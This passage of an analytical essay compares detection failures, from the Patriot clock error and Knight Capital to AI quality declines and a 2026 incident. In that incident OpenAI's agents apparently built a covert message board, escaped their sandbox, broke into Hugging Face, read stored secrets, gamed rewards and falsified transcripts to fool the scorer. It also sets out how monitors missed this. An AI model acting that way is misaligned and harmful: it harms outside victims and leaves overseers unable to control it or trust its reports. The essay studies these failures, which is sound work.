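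The computer counted time in tenths of a second from startup and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. Computers work in binary, where one tenth is an endless string of digits, much as one third is in decimal. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had room for only 24 binary digits. Szpiro, in *To Err is Human, to Really Foul Up Requires a Computer*, calculates that cutting off the rest lost about 0.000000095 seconds from every tenth of a second. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so by then the clock was slow by:

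3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 meters a second, and would cover about 575 meters in that time. GAO gives a shift of 687 meters, which implies a speed of 2,000 meters a second. The table shows how GAO's estimates grow with running time.

| Hours since startup | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
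| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A battery would lose its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

This flaw had mattered much less in the Patriot's original job, shooting down Soviet aircraft in Europe. Crews there would move every few hours to avoid detection, and restarting the system reset the clock to zero. Even after eight hours, the clock error would misplace a plane flying at 1,500 miles per hour by only about 18 meters. In the Gulf War, the batteries generally stayed in one place and faced missiles that flew two and a half times as fast.

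### A warning without a number

The Army could have learned of the problem from its own batteries. Portable data recorders were available, but American commanders decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. That worry was reasonable during a missile war, though they could have tried one recorder on one battery. Israeli commanders used recorders on their Patriots and shared the results.

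On February 11 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software just five days later, on February 16.

But officials believed the Israeli experience was atypical, because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They never worked out how long a battery could run before it became useless. The shift grew steadily with time and the battery failed at 50 percent, so the sum was short:

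8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours

On February 21 the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and announcing that a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long," so crews who were running their batteries long enough to fail had no figure to check against. Officials later told GAO that they hadn't thought more detailed guidance necessary because they presumed nobody would run a battery that long.

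A run of just over 100 hours ending on February 25 would have begun around February 21, the day of the message. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds, and if the crew had done it at any point in the 20 hours before the attack, the gate would probably have been close enough to find the Scud. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough, and the office already had the data to justify one. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because the Army had needed time to arrange air and ground transport.

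This was a reporting failure, since the warning reached the crews without its most useful part. The project office had also failed earlier, when its engineers understood the cause of the error but not its urgency. They could have tested their assumption about running times by asking a few crews how long their batteries had been on.

Turner's account of disasters fits this case better than most of the bank cases. The officials had a fixed belief about how crews used the system, and when evidence arrived from outside their army, they treated it as an exception. Nobody concealed anything or gained from the delay. The clock error kept the battery from firing, but GAO's findings don't prove that a correct clock would have saved the soldiers, because a battery that fires can still miss.

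### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its main regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what went wrong in the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

Knight used an automated router that could split a customer's order to buy 10,000 shares, for example, into smaller orders and send them to different exchanges. One of its old programs, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone activated it again, it would keep sending orders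 after the customer's order was filled.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a trading program for small investors. Knight wrote software for it that would run when an order carried the marker that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new software. From July 27 a technician copied the new software onto the router's eight servers in stages, but missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

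The exchange's program opened on August 1. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but the eighth still had Power Peg, and the marked orders activated it. Knight's router sent millions of orders to fill the 212 customer orders that went through the faulty program. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades for each customer order. It ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

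### The 97 emails

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when orders that some customers had placed for early trading caused one of Knight's internal systems to begin sending automatic emails. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled." By 9:30, when normal trading began, a group of employees had received 97 of them.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts or given anyone the job of reading them, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. This attention failure differed from Société Générale's, where clerks followed up the alerts but believed Kerviel's answers.

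The warning was less clear than it may seem in hindsight. The word "disabled" sounds reassuring, and the recipients may have received many similar messages about harmless errors. But an employee who knew the router would have wondered why a program that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier was producing errors on the morning of a software launch. The SEC concluded that the emails gave Knight a potential opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened. After it opened, staff searched for the cause without using the emails, which named it.

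### Why watching did not help

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the computer could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but the unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion. Exceeding the limit did not stop the router because Knight had not connected the two.

The screen staff used to monitor positions did not show the limits either, so they had to memorize them. It sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so the people who saw it growing could not quickly trace the trades. Knight already had automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

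The simplest control Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has bought 20,000, something is wrong, whatever the cause. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information.

While the orders continued, the technology staff tried to find the fault, which came from the server that had missed the update. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders kept arriving with the marker, and without the new software those seven servers ran Power Peg too. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, since a fault that appears just after an update usually comes from the update.

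Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing without anyone having to understand the fault. Knight had no procedure specifying when staff should do this. As the position grew by millions of dollars a second, they had to diagnose an unfamiliar problem in live trading and decide whether it justified cutting off customers.

### The earlier $7.5 million mistake

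Knight had already had a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011. After a weekend test of its backup systems, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight responded by restricting the hours of the desk's system, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These changes addressed that mistake, but Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders, or what would stop them if they did.

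A regulation that came into force in 2011 required brokers to review these controls. Knight's compliance department mostly compiled a list of existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This kind of review cannot find missing controls. Wells Fargo's auditors made a similar mistake when they confirmed that the bank was good at dismissing employees who cheated but didn't ask why so many did.

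Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival trading firm Getco helped rescue Knight, and the two merged in 2013. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the new regulation.

### Slow drift and fast failure

The Vancouver index is a case of drift. Comparing each day's index with the previous day's could not reveal the problem, because the previous day's figure contained almost the same error. An observer who tracked the index for longer would still have needed months to notice. Suppose that the market typically moves the index by about 8 points a day, up or down. Over *n* days these movements partly cancel out, typically leaving a change of about 8 × √*n* points, while the error grows to 1.26 × *n* points. The error takes about 160 trading days,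 or nearly eight months, to reach twice the typical market movement. Even then, the observer has to rule out a real fall in prices.

Recalculating the index from share prices removes this difficulty. The market's movements affect both figures equally, so the difference between them is the error alone, and an error of 1.26 points would have been visible on the first day. An AI service that loses quality gradually also needs to be compared with a fixed reference point, because a comparison with last week's answers may show nothing. A Patriot crew could have used the number of hours since startup, if the project office had told them how many were too many.

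At Knight, it was easy to see that something had changed. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate that would have taken the account past its $2 million limit within a second. Even if an employee had needed only five minutes to notice the problem, find the cause and switch off the right server, the position would already have reached about $740 million. The detection lag was at most 45 minutes from the first faulty trades, which was shorter than at any of the banks but still far too long.

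A fast failure therefore needs an automatic stop, set in advance. The limit does not have to be precise. The $2 million limit may have been too low for an automatic stop, since the account also held trades for ordinary reasons. But a stop at $100 million, fifty times higher, would have halted the router after about 40 seconds at the average rate. If losses were proportional to the size of the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

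Stopping a system disrupts its work, which helps explain why organizations leave the decision to people. Stopping Knight's trading over a false alarm would have left customers' orders unfilled. A Patriot battery could not defend anything while it restarted, and installing new software took it out of action for at least an hour or two. These disruptions are small compared with the losses in both cases, but they are certain and immediate, and whoever orders an unnecessary stop will have to explain it.

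The distinction between slow and fast failures is not clean, because a failure can have both slow and fast stages. The Patriot's error grew by only 7 meters an hour, but at around the twentieth hour the battery went from finding its target to missing it entirely. Knight's defective program sat on its servers for seven years before the failure, which took 45 minutes.

Knight also fits poorly with Turner's idea of a long incubation period, because the first sign of this fault appeared on the same morning. The theory still applies in a weaker form, because erroneous trades on one desk, including those behind the 2011 loss, had already shown that Knight was poor at stopping bad orders. But Power Peg was not running before August 1, so it had produced no odd events, and closer attention to warnings would not have revealed the fault. According to the SEC, retesting the program in 2005 could have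 revealed the defect, and a simple second check of the servers in July 2012 could have prevented the episode.

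## AI services that got worse without their makers noticing

Knight Capital could have caught its faulty router by counting orders. The quality of an AI model's answers is harder to check, because the same question can produce a different answer each time and many questions have no single right answer. Companies estimate quality with evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a method for scoring the answers. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each released changes that passed their evaluations but made the service worse. Most of this section comes from the companies' own accounts, which outsiders have had little way to check.

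### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. One of them, starting on August 5, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted.

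The second fault began on August 25, when a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally pick words that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third began the same day, when a change to how Claude chooses its next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. Anthropic's incident notices for these two faults mentioned only "some requests".

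Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from the usual complaints. The reports became more frequent late in the month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, one user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and ignored its own plan. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routing change it had made that day.

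The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that makes two mistakes and corrects them still passes a test that checks only whether the finished program works, though a person watching would have noticed both.

The first fault was also too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Suppose Claude normally gets 80 percent of test questions right, but only 60 percent on a wrong server. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. Anthropic would have needed about 500,000 questions in each run to make the drop twice as large as the typical chance difference between two runs. At the 16 percent peak, the drop would have been 3.2 points and 1,250 questions would have been enough, but only if they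 went through the same routing as customers' requests, because questions sent directly to a correctly configured server would not have shown the fault.

Individual users could have a much worse experience than the average suggests, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. One programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

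Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Engineers could not freely read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault. They had a good reason for not reading these records, unlike those who left the margin file unread at Barings.

The mix of symptoms confused the investigators most. The faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so the decline looked random. Anyone testing a single explanation would have found reports that contradicted it. For example, misrouting affected Sonnet 4 but could not explain complaints about Opus, a larger model.

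Anthropic did find part of the problem quickly. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed a software update on August 28. The dates match those of the second fault, but that fault stayed on Sonnet 4 until September 2. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

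Anthropic thanked users in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for the detailed reports that had helped the company isolate the bugs. Routing repairs on Google's and Amazon's cloud services continued until September 16 and 18, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

### ChatGPT, April 2025

OpenAI had made a different kind of mistake that spring by releasing a product despite a warning from its own staff. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

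OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery to how the model was trained. In training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

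Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. In a third check, experienced staff talked to the model. Some reported that its behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically identified flattery as the problem.

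OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, even though it had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for model behavior discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The managers therefore chose good numbers over a vague feeling, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The choice is understandable, since a company that delayed every release that made a tester uneasy would release very little. The testers' warning reached people who could stop the launch, but like the Army's message to Patriot crews, it lacked the detail that would have made it hard to ignore. OpenAI could have asked the testers to collect the answers that bothered them, then compared those with the old version's answers to the same questions.

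The good numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. The training had rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test counted thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Similarly, Kerviel's spreadsheet matched the bank's trading system because he had altered the system to fit it. In OpenAI's case nobody was deceiving anyone, and users probably did like the answers, but the test couldn't show whether the answers were good for them.

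OpenAI profits when people enjoy ChatGPT, so an incentive failure is possible, but its account contains no sign that anyone dismissed the testers for commercial reasons. By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI detected the problem in about three days, much faster than Anthropic did, probably because every user received the same change at about the same time and the symptom was easy to describe.

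### Did the promised fixes work?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. Seven months later it published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a new wave of complaints to three more changes. The table compares the two episodes and assumes Anthropic understood each problem by the time it was fixed.

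| Change | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: requests sent to wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| 2025: nonsensical words | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| 2025: compiler bug | August 25 | September 4 to 12 | 10 to 18 |
| 2026: less thinking by default | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| 2026: earlier reasoning deleted | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| 2026: limit on length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

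These figures don't show that detection got faster. The 2026 length limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the limit. The earlier fixes may have helped in one respect, since Anthropic could immediately confirm that the systems running the model were working properly. The new faults were in the Claude Code program, which is built on top of those systems. Knight had responded similarly to its 2011 loss, by repairing the part that had failed.

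The first change was deliberate. Claude Code had been thinking for so long that it sometimes seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking. In its tests, this had led to "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster answers on most tasks, and it told users about the change in the program. Users noticed the loss more than the tests had suggested. Anthropic knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers from the product in exchange for speed, though its claim that it never intentionally degrades its models may still be true of the models themselves.

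The second was a bug. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money when the user returned. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every turn after that, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, presumably because few tests include a long break. Staff used Claude Code too, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for them to reproduce.

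The third was an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one showed a 3 percent drop.

An AI director at the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 sessions and filed the results on April 2, three weeks before the postmortem, according to Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*. A customer with that many saved sessions has something like the independent record that reconciliation depends on. Other customers had only their impressions, and some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

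Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to introduce risky changes gradually. These remedies are better than adding another test for the last bug, because they could also reveal problems nobody has thought of.

### The habit no test was looking for

A test suite can reveal only the kinds of failure its builders chose to measure. Users run into the others, but report them in scattered complaints that are hard to combine. A typical one on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading*, begins "Maybe it's me" and describes vague, superficial answers without an example an engineer could reproduce.

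OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. While looking into its verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to measure how often it appeared. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after the habit became much more obvious in GPT-5.4, in about March 2026.

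ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the signal used to train it tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI also trained on some of the models' own answers, so a quirk could carry over into the next round of training, as each day's error carried over in the Vancouver index. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

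This drift did no real damage, but a gradual increase in bad medical advice could escape the same tests and would be harder to spot than mentions of goblins. OpenAI did at least act on its staff's impressions this time. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

### Declines that did not happen

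Companies have a reasonable excuse for distrusting complaints that a model has got worse. Willison observes that these complaints often turn out to be wrong. When users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024, Anthropic replied that it had changed neither the model nor the system running it, and that a first investigation had found no widespread problem (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Chance alone will produce many sincere complaints. Suppose a million people each ask 20 questions a week, and the model fails on 10 percent of them. The average user will see two failures that week, but about 1.1 percent of users, or 11,000 people, will see six or more. Some of them will reasonably conclude that the model has become worse, and they may read posts from others who had the same experience.

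A service can also get worse because people start using it differently. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated several weeks of complaints about Codex and published the results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). It found that more sessions had become long enough for Codex to summarize the conversation and continue from the summary. Accuracy fell each time this happened, so those users got worse results even though the model was the same. The investigation found no single large fault.

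The best way to tell these explanations apart is to record which server, hardware and software version produced each answer that a user complains about. If users are only imagining the problem, complaints should be spread across servers in proportion to traffic. A type of server that handles 10 percent of requests should account for about 20 of 200 complaints, and chance would rarely push the number above 30. Sixty would point strongly to a fault. In August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to link complaints to these details. OpenAI built one for the Codex investigation and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. It found that performance was slightly worse on some older hardware, which it removed, and that a bug made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

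A company can also keep a small random group of users on the old version without telling them. If complaints rise equally in both groups, the new version is probably not to blame. This comparison would not have exposed the misrouting, which could affect both groups. To catch faults like that, the company needs to repeat a fixed set of tasks on its live systems. OpenAI did this for different types of hardware and for every version of the Codex program since 0.40. It also moved all its employees to the public setup so they would meet the same faults as customers.

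Even this search missed a fault, which the developer johnzfitch traces in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change in version 0.43, released on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's tests had covered that version and found no decline, presumably because they did not recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing it. OpenAI fixed the fault the next day, 100 days after the release.

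## OpenAI, May to July 2026: warnings seen before agents broke into another company

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI employees saw that AI agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training and test runs where OpenAI had allowed neither. This problem was easier to see than the decline in Claude and ChatGPT, which was hard to detect in any single answer. The work continued, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took nine days to realize that its own agents were responsible.

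OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, includes a dated table of events and is the only source for most of what the company's staff knew. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

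### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from one internal server. The agents used this server to post messages to each other and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

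OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22 percent), some of which are probably impossible. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check their methods too. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could get around it. OpenAI wasn't checking methods, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

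Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

At one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a person would have needed about 24 days to read them all. But a handful would have been enough to show that the board existed, and people at OpenAI had seen an earlier version in May. The table counts the days from July 11, when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

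| Date | Event | Who knew at OpenAI | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left the first note | Apparently nobody | 60 before |
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet | An internal team | 46 before |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call responders | 14 before |
| July 5 | Responders found an intrusion in the server | Responders and their leaders | 6 before |
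| July 7 | Tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart | 4 before |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Staff who contacted it the next day | 5 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Responders, then senior leaders | 9 after |

### May: a team sees the message board

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on the software server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared login. There is no sign that anyone saw the first notes at the time, and a request for a missing file would have looked harmless.

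By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether the team could have stopped the training, or whom it told. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident either did not know what the team had seen or did not grasp its importance. This was a reporting failure, but the published evidence does not show where it occurred.

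According to Willison's summary of a timeline OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, training of a new "highly persistent" model began on June 11, about two weeks after the sighting. That model could use the server and read the messages earlier models had left there, and it later drove the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, the model would at least have started its training without it.

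### June 27: the responders understood the alert

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The on-call responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

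At Société Générale, staff closed alerts because they believed a trader's false explanations. OpenAI's responders, by contrast, had found the true explanation but misjudged how much it mattered. They also seem to have missed the administrator access, which responders found only on July 5.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. A likely one is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like the test working normally. But the agents had permission to attack only the program in each task, so an agent that attacked OpenAI's own server had already ignored one boundary.

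It is also unclear what the responders could decide. They gave advice, but OpenAI has not said who received it. The company later promised clearer rules about "who can stop a run", which suggests the rules were unclear in June. Stopping the run would have lost or delayed one test. Instead, the agents kept control of the server for another eight days.

### July 5 to 7: leaders repair the server and restart the tests

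The next warning came late on July 4, when the server failed because the agents were using it so heavily. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of an intrusion, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The company paused several tests, so somebody had the authority to keep them paused until staff understood what had happened.

OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The leaders heard instead about a security flaw in a server, and they dealt with it competently. They took the server offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the server also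 happened to erase the messages.

Those repairs addressed only the flaw, which was not the whole problem. If OpenAI's leaders had understood the board, they would have had reason to ask why so many separate agents were using the same flaw and whether the agents would look for another.

The earliest runs that the investigators examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet by a different route, and later that day they had a new message board. Most of these agents ran on the model that had trained while the first board was active, and erasing the messages had not changed what that model had learned.

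### July 16 to 20: the victim finds out first

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. According to a Wall Street Journal account described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI may have interrupted the attack earlier without knowing. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process shut the agents down.

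On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI staff had seen the company's agents escape their restrictions several times. OpenAI's records also showed agents using strangers' Hugging Face logins in May, though OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack.

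Nobody seems to have connected these facts. OpenAI has not said whether the people who made the inquiry knew about the earlier incidents. Their job that day was to protect the company's data, so they asked the questions a customer would ask. Ocasio's theory predicts this sort of narrow attention. The tests were still running, and over the next two days agents got further into OpenAI's own systems.

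At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Simply comparing the two companies' findings linked the agents to the attack within a day. This might have worked on July 17 too, though Hugging Face may not have found the server's name by then.

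OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. The detection lag was nine days counting from the first theft of data from Hugging Face, or 55 days counting from the forbidden internet access in May.

### Why no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI has AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and actions and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. Before the incident, they covered many training runs for its strongest models and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They did not cover the ExploitGym tests, in which OpenAI had asked agents to practice hacking with fewer safeguards than usual.

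OpenAI says it had concentrated this monitoring on coding agents rather than research work. It had also switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. That was a good reason to remove the filters, which would have lowered the models' scores, but it doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only reads transcripts doesn't affect the score. The computing power needed for monitoring may have been a factor. OpenAI now says it is using significantly more for this purpose.

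The message board had started in training, where some monitors did run. OpenAI has not said whether those monitors covered the training runs in question or what they flagged.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is believable. Agents had internet access for about 76 hours before they extracted any data, so the monitor could have missed the first two days and still given a day's warning. The agents were also open about their actions. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". More than 50 agents were using the new board within a few hours of its first message, so the monitor would have had many chances to catch one.

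The claim is still weaker than a successful test on new cases, because OpenAI built the current system after the incident, and a monitor should do well on a case its designers have just studied. OpenAI also tuned its monitors to find this kind of behavior for its review of old transcripts, and some of that tuning may have carried over to the current system.

OpenAI has also not published the monitor's false alarm rate. If a test involved 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200, staff would have 100 false alarms to investigate. The outside investigators could not determine the rate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

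On June 27 an alert reached staff, who correctly identified its cause and let the test continue. In July, even a perfect monitor could have done no more than alert people earlier, which would have helped only if they had made a different decision.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed old transcripts and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and received a high reward, which made the model more likely to try something similar again. Anthropic also found incidents of its own by reviewing old transcripts.

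In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't let it set one. The agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. Such a task can look like a success in the results because the post ends up with the right time.

OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as a training run that contributed to the research model progressed. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply, so a chart of the overall rate would not have shown the change. The system drifted while OpenAI was actively training it, and transcripts showing the drift already existed.

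OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them, but the three were connected, and their combination was less surprising by July. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent, and in May persistent agents with impossible tasks had created the first board.

### Altered records and silent agents

Some agents also falsified the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 percent), which showed false results or actions the agent had not taken. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

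OpenAI states that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI has not explained the difference. The tampering left traces because the agents' reasoning and preparations remained visible. Still, an agent that can alter the record of its own actions violates segregation of duties, as Leeson did at Barings.

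Tips were the most common way of catching fraud in the ACFE survey, but OpenAI got none from the about 1,200 agents that could have warned a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered giving a warning. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few agents refused to join the attack, but more than 90 percent of the board's established users took part.

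### The new response rules

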